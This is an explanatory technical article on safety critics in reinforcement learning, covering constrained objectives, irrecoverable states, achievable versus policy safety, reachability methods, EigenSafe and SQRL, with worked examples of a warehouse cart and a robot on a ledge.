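# Safety critics in reinforcement learning: estimating how safe an agent can be in each state

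## Background: agents that learn by trial and error, and the failures they must avoid

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical feedback. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles and industrial plants. On a physical machine, some errors do lasting damage, such as when a walking robot falls and breaks a leg or a car hits a pedestrian. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the future safety of a state, or of an action taken in a state. Its purpose is to predict failures early enough to avoid them.

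### The learning problem

Suppose a robot cart carries boxes along a warehouse aisle that ends in a wall. Once a second, the cart measures its speed and its distance to the wall, which together make up its state. It then picks one of three actions (speed up by one metre per second, hold, or slow down by one) and rolls for a second at the new speed. It picks actions using a rule called its policy, written π, which may involve chance. After each step, the cart receives a reward, such as one point for every metre covered.

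The standard mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, usually below 1, that reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached the present state. The cart's distance alone would not qualify as a state, because predicting where the cart will be a second later also requires its speed.

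The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards to come. Two functions forecast it. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The action-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and follows π from then on. For the best possible policy, the action-value satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′) ]

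where E is the average over the possible next states s′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available afterwards.

This equation can also be used to train the estimates. Suppose the cart holds its speed, earns 4 points, and arrives in a state whose current estimate is 10. With γ = 0.9, the sum is 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13. If the old estimate for holding speed was 11, training moves it some way towards 13. Training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every step instead of waiting for a run to end, but an error in one state's estimate spreads to the estimates for the states before it.

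Many modern agents use two neural networks, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that estimates Q. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) use a typical version of this actor-critic design in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They train the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the bootstrapped sum. To keep that sum stable, they compute it with a second copy of the critic, whose weights move a small fraction of the way, such as 0.005, towards the first critic's weights at each update. They then train the actor to favour actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for randomness so that it keeps exploring. A safety critic works in much the same way, with failures in place of rewards.

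### Reward under a budget

The simplest way to teach the cart to avoid the wall is to give it a large negative reward, or penalty, for hitting it. Thomas and colleagues worked out how large the penalty must be in a deterministic environment. They assume that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, that a collision follows at most H steps after the mistake that made it unavoidable, and that the agent receives a penalty C at every step after the collision. Any C above (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max then makes the best policy avoid collisions altogether.

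When outcomes are random, the penalty controls failure less precisely. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, point out that the designer doesn't know the probability of failure and has no way to cap it. They also consider it inappropriate to combine a chemical plant's yield and an explosion that could kill people into a single number.

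The usual alternative keeps the two apart. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a), which is zero for harmless steps and positive for harmful ones, and a budget d. The agent must

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

This is now the dominant formulation, but it is a weaker requirement than "never fail". Suppose a collision has a cost of 100 and the budget is 25, without discounting. A cart that collides in one run out of five has an average cost of 20, so it meets the budget. More generally, a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, as Tomashevskiy (2026) points out in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*.

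The average also covers starting positions. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) argues that this allows a policy to be unsafe from particular states if it is safe enough from the others. The cart might crash every time it starts close to the wall and never otherwise, yet still satisfy the constraint.

Setting the budget to zero would close both gaps in theory, because costs cannot be negative and so can average zero only if every cost is zero. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that designers usually choose a budget above zero, which conflicts with a rule that must hold in every state. Gu, Yang and colleagues warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a budget of zero can ruin the agent's performance at its task.

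If the cost is chosen carefully, the budget limits the probability of failure, which is closer to what people mean by safety. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assigns a cost of 1 to a failure and ends the run there. Each run's total cost is then either 0 or 1, so the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of failure, as Geibel and Wysotzki also prove. A budget of 0.01 therefore means a failure probability of at most 1%, averaged over starting states.

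Other researchers constrain every step separately. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes setting a hard limit on the cost of each transition, and *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) calls constraints at every decision essential for avoiding accidents. But a limit on the cost of the present step can come too late to prevent an accident.

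### States that are already lost

If the cart brakes as hard as it can from speed v, it still covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres before it stops. From 4 metres per second, that is 6 metres. A cart moving at that speed 5 metres from the wall has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the wall. Even at full braking, it rolls 3 metres in the first second and the remaining 2 in the next.

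With 7 metres left, the same cart can stop a metre short if it brakes immediately. If it holds its speed for one more second, it can no longer avoid a collision. The mistake happens during that second, but a cost that counts only collisions is zero throughout it.

A failure state is a safety violation, such as contact with the wall. An irrecoverable state is not yet a failure, but no policy starting there can avoid one. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. If the same car were a kilometre away, it would have many ways to stay safe. The safe set, which control theorists call the viability kernel, contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever.

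An agent can receive a high reward in a state from which it can no longer avoid failure. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) describes a simplified simulation of a gas turbine in which more fuel produces more power but also increases a humming that can damage the machine. The reward rises with power and falls with humming, and any reward below −1 counts as fatal. Under the paper's equations, the reward is 2.9 when fuel is at 0.9 and humming is at 3. If the agent then cuts the fuel as fast as the controls allow, the next three rewards are 1.9, 0.0 and −3.6, because the humming grows faster than the fuel can fall. Every other sequence of actions also leads to a fatal reward by the third step.

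Rules based only on the present moment are therefore fragile. Tomashevskiy's remedy for the averaging problem sets a per-step limit by dividing the remaining cost budget by the number of steps left. It lowers this limit in dense traffic and replaces any action whose immediate cost exceeds it. Across four simulated driving tasks, this cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. But the accompanying proof assumes that the car has at least one acceptable action in every state it meets, and that assumption eventually fails once the car enters an irrecoverable state.

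Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer can say which states are violations, since a fall or a collision is easy to recognise. They do not assume that the engineer can say which states are irrecoverable, meaning that they lead inevitably to a violation, because this depends on how the machine moves, and so on its mass, its brakes and the grip of the floor. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls the existence of irrecoverable states a major challenge for safe reinforcement learning. Identifying them requires a forecast, either from a model of the machine or from a function learned from experience.

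Hans and colleagues count a state as lost if no policy can guarantee safety from it, which is too strict when failures can happen by chance. If the cart's brakes fail once in a million stops, every state in which the cart is moving would count as lost. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a state as viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated risk. Safety is then a matter of degree, measured by the state's achievable safety, which is the highest probability of staying safe that any policy can reach from that state.

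### Where the idea came from

The idea has roots in both machine learning and control theory. In 2001 Geibel defined the risk of a state as the probability of ending in an error state under a given policy, and his work with Wysotzki treated this risk as a second value function alongside the one for reward. In 2008 Hans and colleagues called a transition fatal if it causes damage, and classified states by whether the agent can still avoid one. In a supercritical state, no policy can rule out a fatal transition. In a critical state, some policy still can, but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. The cart at 7 metres is in a critical state. A safe state is neither critical nor supercritical. They also proposed a learned "safety function" to check actions before the agent takes them, and a backup policy to return the machine to familiar states.

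Control theorists had meanwhile been computing safe sets directly. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis starts from a system's equations of motion and finds the states from which disturbances could force the system into failure, whatever control it applies. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this was not enough for robots. The classical method divides the state space into a grid, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the method in practice to about six. Learned approximations have handled many more. The survey lists results from 2019 with 18 state variables and from 2022 with 112, most of them probably lidar readings.

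The name "safety critic" spread through two papers from October 2020, one by Bharadhwaj and colleagues and the other, *Learning to be Safe*, by Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues. Both papers describe a critic that is trained to predict failure and used to reject risky actions while the agent is still learning. The term was established by 2024, when *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* devoted a section to the safety critic as a standard component.

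### How researchers measure safety

Much of the evidence about safety critics comes from shared simulations. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced the Safety Gym suite and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for the field. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, on the physics simulator MuJoCo. Simulated robots, including a simple point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo", drive to goals, push boxes or press buttons. They incur a cost when they enter hazard zones, touch pillars or knock over vases. In a separate group of tasks, they run as fast as they can under a speed limit.

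The benchmark's two main measures are episode return, the total reward in one run, and episode cost, the total cost in one run. Ji and colleagues divide the return by that of PPO, a common algorithm that ignores cost, and divide the cost by a limit of 25, so a cost above 1.00 exceeds the limit. On the speed tasks, a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45%. Navigation was harder for the same method. When the point robot had to reach goals among hazards, it earned 0.47 times PPO's reward, and its cost was still 1.50 times the limit.

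Those two numbers describe a trained policy but leave out the damage the agent did while learning it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* therefore also reports the average cost over the whole of training. For a robot that learns in a real warehouse, this third number may matter most.

A newer benchmark, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), also measures safety by episode cost. It runs the simulation on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster, and compares seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. No method was best in every setting, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved. *CRAX* counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. A robot that clips a hazard a few times in every run can pass this test, and so can one that commits no violations in most runs but many in a few.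 A low episode cost is therefore evidence of fewer violations, but only weak evidence of a low probability of failure.

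## What a safety critic estimates, and in what sense it is an upper bound

A safety critic predicts how likely the agent is to fail from its current state, whereas episode cost describes runs that have already happened. The likelihood of failure depends on both the state and what the agent does next.

### Policy safety and achievable safety

Policy safety, written S^π(s), is the probability that an agent starting in state s and following policy π never fails. Achievable safety, written S\*(s), is the maximum of this over all policies:

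S\*(s) = max over π of S^π(s)

Both have a version for actions. S^π(s, a) is the probability of never failing if the agent first takes action a and then follows π. S\*(s, a) is the same probability if the agent behaves as safely as possible after a. All four quantities are zero in a failure state. In any other state,

S^π(s) = E[S^π(s′)] and S\*(s) = max over a of E[S\*(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. These are Bellman equations without a reward or a discount factor. For the cart 7 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second, S\* is 1, because braking works, but a policy of holding speed for one more second has a policy safety of 0.

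S\* is an upper bound on the safety of every policy because it is the maximum over all policies. Any single policy gives a lower bound on S\*. If one policy survives from s with probability 0.7, then S\*(s) is at least 0.7. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) notes that choosing actions randomly cannot raise the largest probability of staying inside a set.

Control theorists computed this quantity before anyone called it a critic. *Probabilistic reachability and safety for controlled discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Prandini, 2008) described "maximally safe" policies for a limited number of steps. The method is dynamic programming, which requires a model of the system and solves the problem one step at a time, starting from the last. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) proposed a way to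 learn the quantity from experience instead.

Huh and Yang also define a safe set for stochastic environments. A state is in the set if some policy can keep the probability of failure from that state at or below a tolerance α. This is much like the viable states of Eisele and colleagues, but without a fixed number of steps. The set includes the safe set of each individual policy at the same tolerance. If α is 0.05, for example, it contains exactly the states from which an agent can avoid failure with at least 95% probability.

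### The path and the ledge

Suppose a robot in state A can take either a path or a ledge. The path leads safely to the end of the run. On the ledge, the robot falls with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches state C. There it can take a careful step, which fails with probability 0.2, or a hurried step, which fails with probability 0.5. If the step succeeds, the run ends safely.

| Situation | If the robot is careful in C | If the robot hurries in C |
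|---|---|---|
| Already in C | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Takes the ledge from A | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Takes the path from A | 1 | 1 |

So S\*(C) is 0.8, S\*(A, ledge) is 0.72, and S\*(A) is 1 because the path is available.

These numbers divide the danger into two parts. For any policy π and state s,

1 − S^π(s) = [1 − S\*(s)] + [S\*(s) − S^π(s)]

The first bracket is the danger that no policy can remove. The second bracket is the danger that the agent adds by acting less safely than it could. For the hurrying robot in C, 0.2 of the total 0.5 is unavoidable and the robot adds the other 0.3. The split follows from the definitions because S\* cancels out, so experiments are needed only to estimate the two terms.

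How much danger is unavoidable depends on the robot's current state. If the robot takes the ledge and then hurries, its safety from A is 0.45. It added all of the remaining 0.55 of danger, because it could have taken the path. No policy can remove the 0.2 of danger in C, but the robot could have avoided it one step earlier.

We can also attribute the added danger to individual choices. Choosing the ledge lowers achievable safety from 1 to 0.72, a loss of 0.28. Hurrying loses another 0.3, but only in the 90% of runs that reach C, so its expected loss is 0.27. The total is 0.55. More generally, in a task where every run ends, S\*(s) − S^π(s) equals the expected total of S\*(sₜ) − S\*(sₜ, aₜ) over the run. Each term is the difference in achievable safety between the safest available action and the one the agent took.

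The risk that no policy can remove depends on the robot as well as its surroundings. A robot with better grip might have a third option in C, which would raise S\*(C) even if the ground stayed the same.

The example also shows why a fixed safety requirement can be impossible to meet. If an engineer requires a safety of at least 0.95, the robot can comply in A by taking the path, but not in C, where its best option reaches only 0.8. A rule that rejects every action below 0.95 would reject both the careful and the hurried step in C, even though the robot has to take one of them and the careful step is safer.

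### Whose safety the critic measures

Many critics are on-policy, meaning that they estimate S^π for the policy the agent is currently using. The critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, estimates the probability that a particular safety-constrained policy will fail. An on-policy critic understates achievable safety whenever its policy is not the safest one. For the hurrying robot, an accurate on-policy critic rates the ledge at 0.45, while the ledge's achievable safety is 0.72. With a threshold of 0.7, this critic would block the ledge, although a critic for S\* would allow it.

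In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that rating safety under the learner's own policy can stop an agent from learning. They compare the agent to a beginner who drives off narrow roads several times, concludes that they are very dangerous, and so never practises on them. With an expert ready to take the wheel, the beginner could keep practising. Their method therefore trains a recovery policy solely for safety, along with a critic that rates this policy instead of the learner's. They describe the critic as evaluating the "upper bound of safety in each state".

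They compare it with Recovery RL, an earlier method that also has a recovery policy but whose critic evaluates the learner's policy. They prove that, at the same threshold, a critic for the safest policy permits everything that a critic for the learner permits, and possibly more. In a deterministic environment, it can also identify irrecoverable states, which they call dead ends. If every dead end leads to failure within H steps and failures are discounted by a factor γ per step, the safest policy's discounted failure is zero in every safe state and at least γ^(H−1) in every dead end. A threshold between these two values therefore separates safe states from dead ends.

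The experiments used five simulated navigation tasks in which any violation ended the run. On one task with a simple point robot, the new method earned an average reward of 14.1, against 1.2 for Recovery RL. It also had fewer violations during training (236 against 408) and in test runs (3.5% against 7.8%). With a car, however, it had more violations in test runs than Recovery RL (9.1% against 4.3%), though it still earned more reward (15.4 against 1.8).

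In a separate test that shows the effect on caution more directly, Zhang and colleagues attached each pretrained critic and recovery policy to an agent trained without regard for safety. On the simplest task, neither combination had a violation in 500 test runs. Recovery RL replaced the agent's action in 42% of steps, and the new method did so in 0.9%.

Only part of this improvement comes from the choice of which policy the critic rates. When the researchers made Recovery RL's critic plan over several steps, as theirs does, it became much less cautious but still intervened often. They attribute the remaining caution to errors on actions missing from the training data, and their method avoids querying such actions.

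A critic like this gives a true upper bound only if two conditions hold. First, the recovery policy has to be the safest possible. If it is merely good, the critic estimates the safety of that policy, and another policy may be safer. Second, the agent has to hand over control to the recovery policy when it matters. A robot that accepts the ledge because the critic's estimate is 0.72, but then hurries through C, survives only 45% of the time.

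### Distance from danger instead of probability

Other critics replace the probability with a distance. Let l(s) be a safety margin, a number that is positive when the state is safe and negative in failure. The safety value of a state is the worst margin from there onwards, and under the best policy it is

V\*(s) = max over π of min over t of l(sₜ)

The cart's margin can be negative if we replace the wall with a line on the floor that the cart must not cross. The margin l is then the cart's distance from the line in metres, counted as negative past the line. From 7 metres at 4 metres per second, full braking stops the cart 1 metre short of the line, so V\* is 1. If the cart holds its speed for one second and then brakes, it stops 3 metres past the line, so holding speed has a value of −3. From 5 metres at the same speed, even the best policy ends 1 metre past the line, so V\* is −1.

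V\* is an upper bound in the same sense as S\*, since no policy can achieve a better worst margin. In a deterministic world, a positive V\* means the state is in the safe set, and a negative V\* means failure is certain. S\* can only be 0 or 1 in such a world, so the size of V\* adds information that S\* lacks. The margin also has its own Bellman equation, so a critic can be trained to estimate it by bootstrapping.

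When outcomes depend on chance, the margin and the probability can give different answers about whether a state is safe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assumes the worst possible disturbance, so a state can count as lost because of a gust that almost never occurs. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge that this can be excessively conservative. The worst margin also depends only on the single worst moment. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent trained on it could commit any number of violations smaller than its largest without changing its score.

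### Upper bounds on safety and upper bounds on failure

The word "bound" has three meanings in research on safety critics. In state C, the achievable safety is 0.8, the highest value any policy can reach.

A confidence limit depends on how much data someone has. Suppose an engineer watches the hurrying robot in C 100 times and sees it survive 50 times. A 95% confidence interval for that policy's safety runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. The upper limit can be below 0.8 because it applies only to the hurrying policy. More trials would bring the upper limit closer to 0.5.

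A designer can deliberately bias a critic toward caution by training it to output, say, 0.4 for the hurrying policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues do this and state their result as an upper bound on the probability of failure. That is equivalent to a lower bound on safety, since if the probability of failure is at most 0.6, the probability of safety is at least 0.4. S\*, by contrast, is an upper bound on safety.

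Thomas and colleagues prove a related lower bound. A model predicts a set of possible next states, and they assume the worst one occurs. The resulting value is no higher than the true one as long as the set contains the real next state. In their experiments they averaged over the predictions instead, because assuming the worst case was too cautious and hindered exploration.

Much of the confusion comes from differing sign conventions. For most of these critics, higher values mean greater danger. This table converts them to the convention used here, where higher values mean greater safety.

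| Source | What the critic outputs | In terms of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Failure probability of a safety-constrained policy | 1 − S^π |
| Huh and Yang | Lowest failure probability of any policy | 1 − S\* |
| Zhang and colleagues | Discounted failure of a recovery policy | 1 − S\* if that policy is the safest and there is no discount |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | A deliberately high failure probability | At least 1 − S^π, if the bias works |
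| Ganai and colleagues | Largest violation under the best control | −V\* in lost states, zero in safe ones |

*Iterative Reachability Estimation* also estimates the failure probability of a "safest" policy, but it defines that policy as the one with the lowest expected discounted cost. For example, if one route always leads to a scrape that costs 1, and another has an even chance of a crash that costs 10, the policy with the lowest expected cost takes the first route. Its probability of a violation is 1, even though the other route would lower it to 0.5. One minus the paper's estimate can therefore fall below S\*.

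### When the run has no end

The ledge example has a last step, after which nothing can go wrong, but many machines are supposed to keep running. If a drone has an unavoidable 0.001 risk of failure at every step, it survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. The probability of surviving 10,000 steps is about 0.00005, and it tends to zero as the number of steps grows. If every state carries at least that much risk whatever the agent does, then S\*(s) = 0 for every s. A perfect critic would therefore give a score of zero to both a drone in open air and a drone about to clip a wall, which is a correct upper bound on safety but useless for choosing between states.

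*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) shows that, for a fixed policy and a closed, bounded safe region, the probability of staying safe forever is positive somewhere in the region only if the region contains a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. The proof uses the states where this probability is highest. The probability at each of these states equals its average over the next state, and no next state can exceed the maximum, so the next state must also have the maximum. The same is true at every later step, so the system never leaves these states.

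*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for the best policy, which can keep a process inside a set forever with non-zero probability only if the set contains an "attractor". For a cart, being parked may be such an attractor. If nothing can happen to the cart once it has stopped, S\* is its probability of stopping safely. A drone that must hover through gusts of any strength has no such attractor.

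Researchers usually avoid the problem by considering only a finite number of steps. Huh and Yang assume that every run reaches a terminal state in finite time. Others count only failures within the next T steps, but the choice of T can change which of two states is considered safer. Suppose one state has an immediate failure risk of 0.1 and then 0.0001 per step, while another has a steady risk of 0.001 per step. The second is safer over 50 steps, with a 0.95 probability of avoiding failure against 0.90 for the first, but the first is safer over 1,000 steps, at 0.81 against 0.37.

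A discount factor also keeps safety estimates away from zero. If a drone has a 0.001 risk of failing at each step, it is certain to fail eventually. But with γ = 0.99, its discounted probability of failure is about 0.09, so the critic's safety estimate would be about 0.91.

### EigenSafe: how fast safety runs out

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *EigenSafe*, keep the long horizon and measure how quickly the probability of survival shrinks. Suppose a robot patrols a walkway and can be in the middle or at the edge. From the middle, it stays there with probability 0.8 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.2. From the edge, it returns to the middle with probability 0.3, stays with probability 0.3, and falls with probability 0.4. Its chances of surviving are:

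| Steps | From the middle | From the edge | Edge divided by middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.480 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.398 | 0.199 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.0059 | 0.0029 | 0.50 |

Both columns tend to zero, but the chance of staying safe from the edge soon settles at half the chance from the middle, and both then shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step. The critic learns this ratio and this rate.

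The chance of surviving t + 1 steps is the average, over the next state, of the chance of surviving t steps. For the walkway, this means multiplying the pair of survival chances by a table of transition probabilities between the two safe states, once per step. A pair that shrinks under this multiplication but keeps its proportions is an eigenvector, and the factor by which it shrinks is its eigenvalue. The pair (1, 0.5) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9, because the middle's value becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the edge's becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45. The walkway's other eigenvalue is 0.2, so its contribution becomes negligible within a few steps.

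In general, if S_t^π(s) is the probability of surviving t steps under policy π, then for large t

S_t^π(s) ≈ c · φ(s) · λ^t

Here λ (γ in the paper) is the largest eigenvalue, φ is the matching function of the state, and c is a constant. The eigenvalue lies between 0 and 1 and measures how safe the policy is overall. Jang and colleagues note that a policy with a value of 0.9 would fail within a few dozen steps, so a useful policy needs a value very close to 1. The function φ gives the relative safety of each state. In the paper's example, a small grid where the robot moves as intended 60% of the time, φ ranges from 0.286 in the least safe cell to 1 in the safest.

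Jang and colleagues list the formula's conditions in an appendix. The safe region must be closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities must vary smoothly. There must also be a fixed number of steps in which the system can get from any part of the safe region to any other without failing. They consider this last condition mild for real robots, because noise pushes a machine around. But an irrecoverable state breaks it, since a cart about to hit the wall cannot first get back to the rest of the aisle. The ledge also breaks it, because the robot cannot return from C to A. The theorem therefore fits a robot that balances or patrols better than one that can make irreversible mistakes.

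EigenSafe's eigenvalue also describes only one policy. It measures how S^π decays, so it gives no upper bound on how safe other policies could be. A quantity like S\* would require the highest eigenvalue that any policy can reach.

#### Training the critic

The agent learns a score ψ(s, a) for each action in each state, and a single number λ. For each recorded step, training reduces the squared difference between λ times the present score and the score of the next state and action, which is zero after a failure. Scores of zero everywhere would also make this difference zero, so a second term keeps the largest score near 1. Repeated averaging and rescaling makes the slowest-shrinking pattern dominate, much as on the walkway. The method needs no discount factor, which the researchers say can undermine a critic's guarantees.

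To train a safe policy, the method requires λ to stay above a target. No single action determines λ, so the method uses an equivalent rule that the expected score after each step must be at least the target times the score before it. In the experiments, the target is exactly 1. Where every step carries some risk, no policy can reach that target, so training constantly pushes the policy towards safety.

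#### Experiments

The first experiments used four simulated tasks. A running robot had to keep its body low, a hopping robot had to keep its body high, a lunar lander had to limit its speed and tilt, and a four-legged robot had to carry a ball on its back. Jang and colleagues compared EigenSafe with SAC, a standard algorithm that ignored the constraints, and with two safe-learning methods, including the one from *Iterative Reachability Estimation*. They plotted total reward against the number of steps before the first failure, using four training runs per method. EigenSafe had the best balance between reward and steps before failure on every task.

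They attribute this to a more accurate assessment of safety. The comparison supports the method as a whole but does not isolate that cause, because it does not include a check of the critic's scores against measured survival rates on these tasks.

In the second experiment, a real robot arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. The researchers recorded 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures, and used both to train an imitation policy and the critic. At every step the policy proposed 50 actions, and the robot took the one with the k-th highest safety score. Across most settings, higher-ranked actions led to more safe and successful runs. The tenth-ranked action worked best, and did better than a policy trained only on the successful demonstrations. In one failed run without this filter, the score dropped when the robot gripped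 the bowl badly, before any almonds fell.

The exception was the top-ranked action, which did worse than the tenth. The researchers explain that the highest score often goes to an action unlike any in the data, for which the critic's estimate is unreliable. Each setting had only 20 trials, so small differences between settings could be due to chance.

A safety critic learns about danger from recorded failures, so where data is scarce it may not distinguish a safe region from an unfamiliar one. It may also overestimate safety early in training, while the policy is still changing.

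## Training a critic from records of failure

The simplest data for training a safety critic is a log of the agent's steps in which each state is labeled "failed" or "did not fail". *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses such labels because people can supply them more easily than a graded cost. But a state is labeled "failed" only once the failure has happened, so the critic must also learn to assign risk to earlier states, where the agent could still have avoided the failure.

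### From labels to probabilities

Since the labels mark failures, it is easier to work with the failure probability F^π(s, a) = 1 − S^π(s, a), for which lower values mean safer. Let c(s) be 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and suppose that every run stops at its first failure. In a failure state, F is 1. In any other state it is, like S^π, an average over the possible next states:

F^π(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · E[F^π(s′, a′)]

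where a′ is the action that π takes in s′. The factor 1 − c(s) ends the count at the first failure. Without it, the formula would add up violations, and a robot certain to scrape the wall three times would have a "probability" of 3.

A neural network F_θ can learn this quantity from recorded steps. For each step, training reduces the loss

[F_θ(s, a) − (c + (1 − c) · γ · F̄(s′, a′))]²

where F̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network, as in an ordinary critic. With γ = 1, the network learns the failure probability itself. Most implementations use a smaller γ, which changes what the critic learns.

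Suppose the critic starts with an estimate of 0.1 everywhere, and the cart starts braking 5 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second but still crashes. Training first raises the estimate for the crash itself towards 1. It then raises the estimate for the state 2 metres from the wall, because the crash comes next, and after that the estimate for the state at 5 metres. The critic eventually assigns a high failure probability to a state labelled "did not fail". Srinivasan and colleagues note that an ordinary classifier would be enough to predict the label of a single time step, but that predicting failure over a longer future requires bootstrapping.

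### Whose failures the critic predicts

The loss does not specify which action a′ to use in the next state, and this choice determines which policy's failure probability the critic learns. The robot on the ledge has a 0.1 risk of falling before it reaches C. Suppose it now always hurries in C, but its old records contain equal numbers of careful and hurried steps.

| Next action used in training | Failure probability in C | Failure probability of taking the ledge |
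|---|---|---|
| The current policy's action (hurried) | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| The recorded action (half careful, half hurried) | 0.35 | 0.415 |
| A recorded action with a failure estimate of at most 0.3 (careful) | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| The safest action (careful) | 0.2 | 0.28 |

In Recovery RL, the critic estimates the risk of failure under the robot's current policy, which combines two policies. A task policy proposes actions, and a recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk is too high. Thananjeyan and colleagues also train the critic on recorded violations before the robot starts learning its task. These records need not come from successful attempts at the task.

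The recorded action is the easiest to use because the log already contains it. But a log of a whole training run mixes actions from every policy the agent has had, including the earliest and least skilled.

Restricting a′ to actions below a threshold removes the worst of those habits. How much it removes depends on the threshold. At 0.6 instead of 0.3, both steps in C would be acceptable, and the estimate for the ledge would return to 0.415. Using the safest action removes them all, and turns the recursion into one for achievable safety:

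F\*(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · E[min over a′ of F\*(s′, a′)]

with F\* = 1 − S\*. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, prove both recursions, in the safety convention, for an agent that doesn't know which of several tasks it faces. There the "state" must include the agent's current beliefs about the task, because the same physical position can be safe under one task and dangerous under another.

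### SQRL: practise where failure is cheap

An agent can't learn to predict failures without seeing some. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore divide learning into two phases in their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The agent first practises a simpler or safer task where failures do little harm, for instance in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot with a person standing by. It then learns the target task while the critic restricts its actions.

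The actor is trained with SAC, whose bonus for randomness makes it try many actions, including dangerous ones. The agent chooses among actions by a procedure called masking. At each step it samples several actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated failure probability exceeds a threshold ε, and picks one of the rest, favouring those more likely under the policy. If every sample exceeds ε, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. During practice the researchers choose actions just below the threshold, because the outcomes show whether the critic separates safe actions from unsafe ones correctly.

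They argue that a critic trained on the whole mixture of past policies would be too pessimistic. A cautious step early in a run can look dangerous because the untrained policy that took it later fell. Yet the critic needs varied data that includes many dangerous situations. They therefore have the critic evaluate the masked policy, which can take only the actions the critic allows. This gives a safe action in the log a fair estimate, because the critic assumes that more safe actions follow it. Since the critic restricts the policy's actions and the policy affects what the critic learns, they train the two together. They also keep a small separate store of recent runs for the critic.

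The method described in the appendix departs from this plan. The masked policy collects the runs, but the next action a′ in the loss comes from the policy without the mask. Early in training, the critic rated almost every action as likely to fail, so masking with it would have excluded most of the safe ones. With this target, the critic learns the failure probability of the unmasked policy, whichever policy collected the data. The two policies may still be close, at least in the second phase, when training also penalises the actor for proposing actions above the threshold.

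The second phase starts from the practised policy and can reuse the critic because the failure label does not depend on the reward. A fall, for example, counts as a failure at any speed. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in this phase keeps its discounted failure probability below ε under four assumptions. The critic must be exact, practice must have covered every state and action the agent will meet, any action that can cause an immediate failure must do so with probability above ε, and every state short of failure must offer an action that can lead to another such state. The last assumption rules out irrecoverable states, such as the cart 2 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second, where every action ends in a crash. Srinivasan and colleagues state that they do not rely on these assumptions in their experiments.

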